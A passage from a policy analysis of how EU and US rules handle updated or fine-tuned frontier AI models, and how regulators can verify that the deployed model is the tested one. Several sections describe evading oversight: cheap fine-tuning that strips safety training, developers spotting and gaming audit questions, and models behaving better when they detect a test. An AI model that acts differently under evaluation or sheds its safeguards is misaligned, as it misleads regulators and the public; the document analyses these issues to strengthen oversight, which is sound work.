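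Later training also counts towards the compute threshold in both states. A developer might release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold of 10^26, and later add 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make it a frontier model, so the developer would need a transparency report for the updated version even though it didn't need one for the original. New tools and longer reasoning don't count towards this total, even if they make the model much more capable.

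### The EU treats all versions as one model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run in which it learns from a vast amount of data. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to that lifecycle. The guidelines therefore avoid the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. Two products with different names can be one model in EU law if they come from the same run.

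Throughout the model's lifecycle, the developer must keep the technical documentation up to date, apply its copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, continuously assess and reduce systemic risks. The guidelines allow a mixture of constant monitoring and more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories also keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after the model's release, which should help an authority work out what a developer was claiming at a given time.

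However, the same approach can delay the duties. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines extend this grace period to the model's entire lifecycle. A developer that keeps updating an old model can therefore wait until August 2027 to bring a version released in 2026 into compliance, while a competitor that released a model from a new pre-training run that year had to comply at once.

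The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has promised to revise them when experience requires, and the July 2025 version still appears to be current. The AI Office has since answered common questions about the rules, including how duties shift when another company fine-tunes a model, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

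### The one-third compute rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model in principle becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical indicator is training compute. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

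For a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^26. At the illustrative price of $1 million per 10^24 operations, a customer would have to spend $200 million on fine-tuning to reach it. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of the EU's threshold for the most advanced models, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In this example, a customer that spends $5 million on 5 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning is far below the ordinary threshold but above this lower one. Whether it takes on a provider's duties may therefore depend on whether the original developer has disclosed the training compute. But many customers could estimate it, especially if the developer has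 published the model's size, and the guidelines accept estimates within 30%.

The Commission uses a proportion because a given amount of new data takes more compute to train into a large model than into a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. A proportion is sensible if the aim is to measure how much someone has added to a model, but it works badly for changes that remove something.

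In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A company that does the same to a more dangerous model greatly changes its systemic risk while using almost no compute. The Commission could still argue that the company is a provider, because the compute figure is only an indicator. But the company could reply that it had relied on the one number the guidelines gave it, and a court might well sympathize.

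### When a signatory must update its model report

Signatories to the Code of Practice that develop the most advanced models explain in a model report to the AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they must update this report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

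The Code's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities from further training, new tools or more computation per answer. They also include changes in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

New research can also require an update, even if the model hasn't changed. If outside scientists find a better way to draw out dangerous knowledge, an old test result may turn out to have understated the risk. The American definitions don't cover this case, because they apply only when the developer modifies the model.

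For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. The interval catches gradual changes that no single update would reveal. The exceptions presumably exist because the interval can also make safety engineers rewrite the report for a model that has barely changed.

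A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has to assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle. According to the guidelines, it may receive more requests for information, including about modifications, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

### Changes planned and assessed in advance

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

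A recruitment company could therefore plan to retrain its program every quarter on new job titles and set the accuracy and bias tests that each version must pass. Those updates wouldn't need a new assessment, but using the program to decide whom to dismiss would, because that would change its purpose. The weakness is that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so the company that wants to make the change also approves the plan for it.

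Under American medical device law, a manufacturer applying to sell a device can also submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

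For example, a manufacturer might sell software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the software for a new brand of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If it finds only 88%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Looking for tumors is a new use, so it falls outside the plan however well the software performs, and the manufacturer would normally need a new authorization. The manufacturer would also normally need one to rewrite the plan with a lower pass mark.

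The FDA authorized an early plan of this kind in February 2020, for software that guides people taking ultrasound images of the heart. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency express power to approve such plans, and the FDA finalized its guidance for AI devices two years later. Most of the more than 1,000 AI devices it has authorized have no such plan. The FDA's experience shows that a regulator can approve changes to AI products in advance. Whether the updates have been safe is unclear, because manufacturers record most of them in their own files and there is little public evidence on how patients have fared.

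A frontier developer could use a similar plan for the claim about biological weapons. A regulator might approve up to 5% of additional training on coding and mathematics, as long as each version passes a secret biological test. The plan would have to set a pass mark and limit retests. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the test until a dangerous version passed by luck.

The stroke software does one job, so the FDA can tell when the manufacturer has given it another. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of jobs, which limits the comparison with medical devices. Training such a model on mathematics might unexpectedly improve its abilities in biology. A plan for a frontier model would have to define the abilities the model must not gain and exclude changes with unpredictable effects, such as connecting it to laboratory equipment.

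### One model through 2027

Imagine a large frontier developer that has signed the Code. In January 2027 it releases a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations. Its framework counts a modification as substantial if it adds at least 10% to the training compute. During the year the developer makes three updates:

- In March it tightens the filter that blocks questions about pathogens.
- In June it adds web search and lets the model reason for ten times as long.
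- In October it adds 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, about 17% of the original compute.

In November a customer also fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10^24 operations, less than 1% of the original.

| Change | New transparency report in California and New York? | New risk assessment and model report update in the EU? | New provider of the model in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: stricter filter | No | No, if it only makes the model safer | No |
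| June: search and longer reasoning | No | Yes, before release, if the change is material | No |
| October: further training | Yes | Yes, before release, if the change is material | No |
| November: customer's fine-tuning | No | Only if it materially changes how people use the model | No, if the customer knows or can estimate the original compute |

The June update probably adds the most biological risk, yet the developer can release it in the United States without publishing anything. The AI Office would receive a new assessment, but American readers would have only the January one. If the framework had defined a substantial modification by test results, the June update might have required a report in both states.

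Suppose a recruitment company has been selling a program built on this model since the spring of 2027. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to programs already on sale on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The company can adopt the October version in November without losing its exemption. If it waits until January 2028, the change might bring the whole program under the rules.

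This gives companies a reason to rush out changes before the deadline and avoid them afterwards. An employer could be using an outdated program in 2029 because its supplier doesn't want to pay for a conformity assessment. Some delay was unavoidable, since the EU's technical standards weren't ready. But a final compliance date for private companies, like the one for public authorities, would have kept them from benefiting indefinitely by leaving old software unchanged.

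### Is each version a new violation?

In California and New York, each substantially modified version needs its own compliant report, so a developer that publishes no reports for three such versions has probably committed three violations. A narrow definition of "substantially modified" reduces both the number of reports required and the number of possible violations. The developer in the example needs only one new report in 2027, although it released three updates.

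It is harder to say whether an old claim becomes false when the model changes. The model might have been below the danger threshold, as the January report stated, until the June update raised it above. Both states forbid a developer to "make" a false statement, and the developer made this one when it was true. An attorney general could argue that the developer repeats the claim whenever it presents the January report as describing the current product. That argument is stronger if the June version has the same name and its web page links to the old report. A developer can avoid the dispute by stating clearly which version it tested.

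In the EU, the single lifecycle makes it easier to treat a failure as one continuing breach. If the developer released the model in January without an adequate biological assessment and completed one only in October 2027, the breach lasted until then, and the five-year limit for a fine would run to October 2032. Releasing a new version in March wouldn't end the breach unless the developer also did the missing assessment.

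In return, the developer can argue that one breach on one model should bring one fine, however many versions it released. The Commission could still treat the failure to reassess the model in June as a separate breach, because the new tools created a separate duty. False answers to the Commission are harder to fit into this scheme, since the rules don't specify whether the breach ends when the developer sends the answer or when the developer corrects it.

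The same five-year limit applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports on draft rules under which any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period.

### Who answers after a customer's fine-tune?

Under the guidelines, a customer normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification exceeds the one-third threshold. The customer's duties then mostly cover its own modification, such as documenting the new training data, while the original developer remains responsible for the original model. If the original was one of the most advanced models, the customer must also notify the Commission and manage the modified model's systemic risks.

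Where the fine-tuning happens also matters. Many developers let customers upload training data while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. If the developer counts as the modifier, the change is part of the developer's own model lifecycle, and the developer must assess the risk. This seems fair, because the developer can inspect the data, test the result and refuse to run it, which it could not do if it had published the weights.

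That leaves a gap for small modifications to downloadable models. A customer that removes the safety training for a few dollars probably isn't a provider of the model, and the original developer no longer controls it. But the developer could reasonably have foreseen such changes, so its risk assessment should include them. A claim that the model refuses dangerous requests would be misleading if the developer knew that anyone could remove the refusals in an afternoon and didn't say so.

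In California and New York, the customer is very unlikely to be a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute the company itself has used. The New York State Senate text also lets a large developer argue that someone else is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or safety incident. That argument could help the developer in a lawsuit over an attack that used a fine-tuned copy, but it is not a defense to having published a false report about the original model.

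The rules for high-risk systems assign responsibility more clearly. A company that substantially modifies such a system, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, becomes its provider. The original provider is no longer the provider of the modified system but must help the new one with documentation, known failures and access for testing. The Digital Omnibus made refusing to help punishable by a fine in the AI Act's second tier.

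The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which could take only one sentence in its terms of service. This exception is reasonable for a small company whose product a stranger has misused, but less so for a large developer that bans high-risk uses in its terms and still sells to recruitment companies. An authority should ask whether such a developer meant the ban to be followed.

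### When can the Commission reopen a case?

A developer that the European Commission has investigated and cleared can't assume that the result covers later versions of its model. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lets it reopen a closed case on a general-purpose model if the systemic risks have changed significantly. It can also do so if the developer breaks binding commitments, if the measures the Commission requested don't work, or if the decision to close the case relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The regulation introduces these grounds with "including", so others are possible.

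In the 2027 example, the Commission might close a case in May after finding that the model was below the danger threshold. The June update could justify reopening the case, because search and longer reasoning might have changed the risk. The March filter would be a poor reason to reopen it, unless the developer had exaggerated how well the filter worked.

The AI Office has a similar power over the systems it supervises. According to the European Parliament and Council, it can close an investigation by making the company's commitments binding, and reopen it if the facts change materially, the company breaks a commitment or the information provided was misleading. A company that promised to keep a filter on its chatbot could therefore have its case reopened if it replaced the model behind the filter, even if it had kept its promise.

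A developer can also ask the Commission to accept that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

Allowing the Commission to reopen closed cases creates some uncertainty for developers, which might discourage them from settling. But otherwise, a developer could submit a cautious version of a model for investigation and release a stronger one the day after the case closed. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by listing in its closing decision the changes that would lead it to reopen the case.

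### Broad or narrow triggers?

A broad trigger requires a new report or test after almost any change. If a full biological test takes three weeks and costs $500,000, a developer that makes 40 changes a year would spend $20 million on testing, and the delay would usually be worse than the cost. When a developer discovers that a phrase gets past its filter, it should fix the filter the same day. A rule that made it wait three weeks would leave the model more dangerous during that time and might discourage its engineers from looking for such gaps.

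A narrow trigger, by contrast, can miss a large change made in small steps. If a developer must report only updates that raise the model's score on a biology test by at least 5%, it could release ten updates in a year that each raise the score by 4%, for a total increase of 48%, without reporting any of them. This could happen without planning, because frequent small updates are a normal way to improve software. The one-third compute rule has a similar weakness, because it doesn't specify what happens if several companies modify a model in turn, each using slightly less than a third of the original compute.

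The simplest remedy is to compare each version with the last one that was fully tested, not with the previous release. In the example, the second update would then trigger a report, because its score would be 8% above the tested version's. Similarly, under American device law, a manufacturer seeking to show that a new product is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under a plan. The Code's six-month interval also limits how far a model can drift.

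Safety fixes need a faster route to release. A developer could release a stricter filter after a short automated test and submit a full assessment within 30 days. Calling an update a safety fix shouldn't be enough to qualify, since retraining a filter to block more questions about viruses might make it miss some about toxins. The short test should therefore cover every danger mentioned in the original claim, and developers should complete the full assessment before releasing any update that also adds abilities.

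The Code's trigger is the best of the existing ones for claims about dangerous abilities, because it depends on what the model can do and covers changes that don't alter the weights. It still leaves the developer to judge what is "material". The American definitions leave even more to the developer, but legislators could easily improve them by requiring every framework to count new tools and longer reasoning as changes, and to measure change from the last fully tested version.

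## How can a regulator tell that the model in use is the model that was tested?

A developer can change a model's weights, instructions, filters or tools without changing its public name. If an expert tests the service in June and gets a worse result than the developer published in January, the developer can reply that the published result was accurate for the model as it was in January.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim "unbound" if nobody can later work out which configuration it described. One of their examples is xAI's chatbot, Grok. Authorities in the EU and the United States acted quickly after reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI released to fix the problem.

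A regulator has to check both whether the model has changed and whether it is still as safe as the developer claims, because a model may still meet the claim after a change, or may behave worse in ordinary use than in the test without having changed.

### Version names and hashes

The strictest kind of version number is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. If a single number in the model's weights changes, so does the hash. A regulator could record the hash of the tested weights in January and ask for it again in June. Comparing the two shows with near certainty whether the files are identical, but it doesn't prove that the company's servers are running that file. It also doesn't detect changes to instructions, filters and tools unless the hash covers them. The regulator needs either access to the weights or trust in whoever computed the hash.

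Most customers see only a model's name, sometimes with a date that is supposed to mark a fixed version. OpenAI has also attached identifiers to some answers, meant to show the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these identifiers between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt, with the same settings, to six model names. The dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different identifiers.

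OpenAI doesn't publicly explain exactly what the identifier covers, so a new one might mean new weights or just a different server. Because the identifier changes often, it is of little use for linking a model to a test result.

### Comparing answers

A regulator without inside access can compare the service's answers with a sample from the tested model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or part of a word). Let A be the average similarity between two answers from the tested model, B the average between two answers from the service, and C the average between one answer from each. The difference between the models is then

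D = A + B − 2C.

If two answers from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 15 (C), D is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. If the service were running the tested model, C would also be about 20 and D would be close to zero. To see how often chance alone would produce a D this large, the researchers repeatedly compared two samples from the tested model and counted the times it did.

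With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed the model or added a hidden watermark to its text. The researchers then spent less than $1 per test to check 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of them differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Companies often compress models to save money, so a difference doesn't by itself show that a service is dangerous or dishonest.

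Newer tests are much cheaper to run continuously. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities they gave for the first token of the answer. Even one step of additional training changes these probabilities detectably. Over four months, the team found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, but none of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Only 23% of the services available to them through a large marketplace return the probabilities.

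The same method found no changes at OpenAI in the second half of 2025, even in a dated model version that returned 129 different identifiers the following spring. The periods don't overlap, but many of the identifier changes probably had no effect on the answers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need probabilities. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer, so the service sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. In one of these, the host had replaced the model with an entirely different one, as its public log confirmed. The method fails when a service hides the start of the model's reasoning.

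### Harmless changes and false accusations

A very sensitive test also flags changes that don't matter. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding services whose providers may legitimately add instructions or turn off a model's extended reasoning. When an honest provider turned reasoning off, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the service every time. Collecting more answers worsens the problem because it makes harmless differences easier to detect.

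*CertClaim* lists the permitted configurations in advance and records how the model behaves in each. Its test rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. The test kept false accusations at an acceptable level in all 18 experimental settings, though it missed some models made by blending the claimed model with a closely related one.

The table shows accuracy as AUC, the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The last row comes from a different experiment, so its score can't be compared directly with the others.

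| Test | What the regulator needs | AUC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text answers | 0.67 on small changes | $146 a year, run hourly |
| Token probabilities | A service that returns them | 0.92 | $0.14 a year, run hourly |
| Near-ties | The first word of each answer | 0.90 | $2.20 a year, run hourly |
| Lu and colleagues | Results for every permitted configuration | 0.99 | Not reported |

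Regulators could adopt the idea by making developers register their permitted configurations along with their claims. Each configuration would first have to pass the biological test. Otherwise a developer could register a dangerous configuration, and it would still pass the identity test.

An identity test also can't replace asking the model dangerous questions. Even after Lu and colleagues adjusted the older test for permitted settings, it did worse than chance at telling one model from a copy with its refusals removed. The test's prompts come from Wikipedia, and a model seldom has reason to refuse them.

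A provider might also send only some requests to a different model. *CertClaim* caught 88% to 100% of services that diverted half their traffic this way. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give, so it should detect the diversion of a small share of requests more easily than a test of averages would.

### Attested hardware

Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses one to link a model to its test. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the auditor loads the encrypted questions, so neither has to reveal its data to the other. The chip computes hashes of both, runs the test and signs a record connecting the hashes to the result. When a customer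 later uses the service, the chip signs a similar record with each answer, and the customer can check that the model's hash matches that of the tested model.

This check detects any change inside the sealed area, including one designed to fool the output tests. It has no error rate like those in the table, because it compares hashes instead of estimating a difference. But it misses a search tool or filter running on another computer, and it can confirm a result even if the test was badly designed. The regulator needs the developer's cooperation and has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on an up-to-date list of approved software. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack these sealed areas.

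The prototype ran a small model for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues think newer processors could reduce the difference to about five times. Even then, a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would have to spend about $5 billion to run them this way. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing models in use, including ways of verifying them, and found none adequate against a company with the resources of a state.

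A regulator that can demand the weights, as the AI Office can, could also rerun a customer's question on its own copy of the model and compare the answers. Models choose their words partly at random, using a starting number called a seed, but *DiFR* (2025) points out that sharing the seed makes the process almost repeatable. With the seed, the regulator should get nearly the same answer as the customer if both used the same model.

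### Testing as an ordinary customer

A regulator that buys access under an ordinary name gets the same service as the public, including its filters. The regulator needs only an account and a way to pay. This method doesn't show what the model could do without its filters, and its accuracy depends on the number of attempts.

Keeping tests secret matters because a company that recognizes a test can prepare for it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report about Meta and scam advertisements in Japan. According to the report, Meta found out which search terms Japanese regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that appeared. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements, and Meta avoided having to check all its advertisers.

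A regulator can catch this kind of manipulation by secretly asking some of the official questions beforehand. If the developer alters m of the n official answers, and the regulator already knows the honest answers to k of them, the chance of catching at least one alteration is about

1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

If a test has 500 questions, the developer alters 10 answers and the regulator has asked 50 of the questions beforehand, the chance of catching the developer is 64%. If the developer has to alter 50 answers, the chance rises above 99%. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the real questions in a much larger set, so that a cheating developer has to alter more answers. They studied models that answer yes or no. A chatbot's answers vary, so a regulator would have to ask each question several times before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

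Undercover tests have already exposed false claims by unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model services from three of these resellers, and eleven failed an identity check. This is a good reason to buy access directly from a developer when testing its claims, though it isn't evidence about the developers themselves.

A regulator can disguise tests better in some subjects than in others. Lu and colleagues built a simple program that, after seeing ten leaked tests, recognized over 99% of their artificial coding tasks but only about 1% of tasks taken from real software projects. Questions about making a pathogen more dangerous stand out however they are worded. A regulator could ask harmless questions that require similar laboratory skills, but the answers wouldn't show whether the filter works.

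### What Volkswagen's inspectors missed

Car regulators learned from the Volkswagen case that a manufacturer can hide differences between how a car performs in tests and in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

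Researchers from West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Volkswagen recalled its American cars that December for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015.

Since September 2017, the EU has required new car models to pass an on-road test as well as a laboratory test. Since 2020, member states have also had to check at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered. The European Commission runs its own checks and can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per faulty vehicle. The same approach would suit AI models, with an expensive test before sale, cheaper checks afterwards and a penalty for failing them.

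Cars now receive software updates after sale, so the software in use can also differ from the software that was approved. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets approval rules for these updates. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, said the regulation is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the manufacturer must assess whether each update changes something the authorities approved.

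Under the regulation, a software identification number covers the software relevant to a particular approval, such as the one for braking. An update that affects the approval gets a new number, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. The system is still incomplete. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records that in February 2026 France was pressing for the numbers to be included in more of the individual vehicle regulations, while the carmakers' association doubted that this would add much.

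An identification number wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the software that did it was already in the cars when regulators approved them. Only a test of how the cars behaved on the road could reveal it. AI regulators likewise need to check how a model behaves in use, as well as whether it is the model that was tested.

### A model can cheat without a cheat

An inspector can borrow a car from its owner and test its exhaust without telling the manufacturer, but a hosted model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can see every question and change the answer. The exhaust test also has only a few gases to measure against fixed limits, while a model has thousands of abilities and few agreed ways to measure them.

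Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognize the test, but an AI model may behave differently under test even if nobody designed it to. If training rewards cautious answers in situations that look like tests, the model may become more cautious in those situations than elsewhere. Research since 2025 has found that leading models can often tell tests from ordinary use, and that some behave better when there are signs of a test. It is still hard to measure how much this distorts any particular safety result.

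Investigators may therefore find no incriminating code or email. A developer that had no reason to expect the problem would probably avoid a penalty under the good-faith exception in the American laws, but it would still need to correct its claim. The exception would be harder to use if the company published only the better result after its own researchers had seen the difference. Testers can look for the problem by making the same request twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once in the form a real customer would use.

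### A retesting rule

A sensible rule would require a full test after every declared major change and random, cheaper checks in between. If a model failed a check, the developer would have to pay for a full retest. For general-purpose models, that charge would need new legislation.

Suppose again that a developer releases 40 versions a year, two of them with major changes, and that a full biological test costs $500,000 and takes three weeks. A check consists of 500 attempts through an ordinary account and costs $25,000, mostly for experts to judge the answers. The developer claims a failure rate of 1%, and a model fails the check if 10 or more of the attempts produce failures. As calculated earlier, the check wrongly fails 3% of models with a failure rate of exactly 1% and catches 54% of models with a rate of 2%.

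If every failed check led to a full retest, 12 checks a year would cost an honest developer an average of $180,000 for false alarms. The regulator should therefore first confirm a failed check with a second one of 2,000 attempts, which costs $100,000. This second check wrongly fails about 2% of models with a 1% failure rate and catches about 95% of those with a 2% rate. It reduces the honest developer's expected retest costs to about $3,600 a year.

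The costs in the table are for a model that meets its claim. The last column is for a case where an undeclared update has doubled the failure rate and later versions keep the fault. In that case, each time the two checks are run, they together have about a 51% chance of exposing the fault.

| Rule | Expected yearly cost | Average time a bad update stays in use |
|---|---|---|
| Full test of every version | $20 million | None, if the full test catches it |
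| Two full tests and 12 random checks | $1.34 million | About two months |
| Two full tests and a check after each of the other 38 changes | $2.08 million | About nine days |

Testing every version would also take 120 weeks a year if the tests ran one after another, so the developer would have to run several at once or release far fewer updates. The random checks cost only 7% as much, but two months is a long time for a dangerous model to remain on sale.

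Checking after every change is probably worth the extra $740,000. The regulator can run one of the cheap output tests every hour and start a check when the answers shift, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer to announce changes. Chauvin and colleagues suggested using their 2025 method this way, as a first alarm that leads to a deeper investigation. The regulator should also keep a few random checks in case the hourly test misses a change.

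The $500,000 retest charge pays for the work but is too small to deter a developer that gains $50 million from a bad update. The checks help more by raising the chance of detection, since monthly checks would expose the update about 99% of the time over six months. If half of those cases led to a penalty, a fine of just over $101 million would remove the expected gain, compared with $500 million when the chance of a penalty is 10%. The EU could fine a large developer $101 million, but California's cap is far lower.

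Hiding a major change needs its own penalty, even if the new version turns out to be safe. A developer that doesn't declare the change saves $500,000 and avoids three weeks of delay. If a month's delay costs it $50 million, it saves about $35 million in all. If monitoring leads to a penalty in nine cases out of ten, the fine has to exceed $39 million to outweigh that saving.

New tools and much longer reasoning should count as major changes under this rule, because if they make a model useful to someone building a weapon, even nine days could be too long. For smaller updates, *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) offers a way to cut costs by paying experts only where the old and new versions disagree. At $50 an answer, judging 2,000 answers costs $100,000. If the versions differ on only a tenth of the questions, the bill falls to $10,000. Someone still has to decide which differences matter,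 because two long answers about a pathogen can look alike but differ in the one step that makes the method work.
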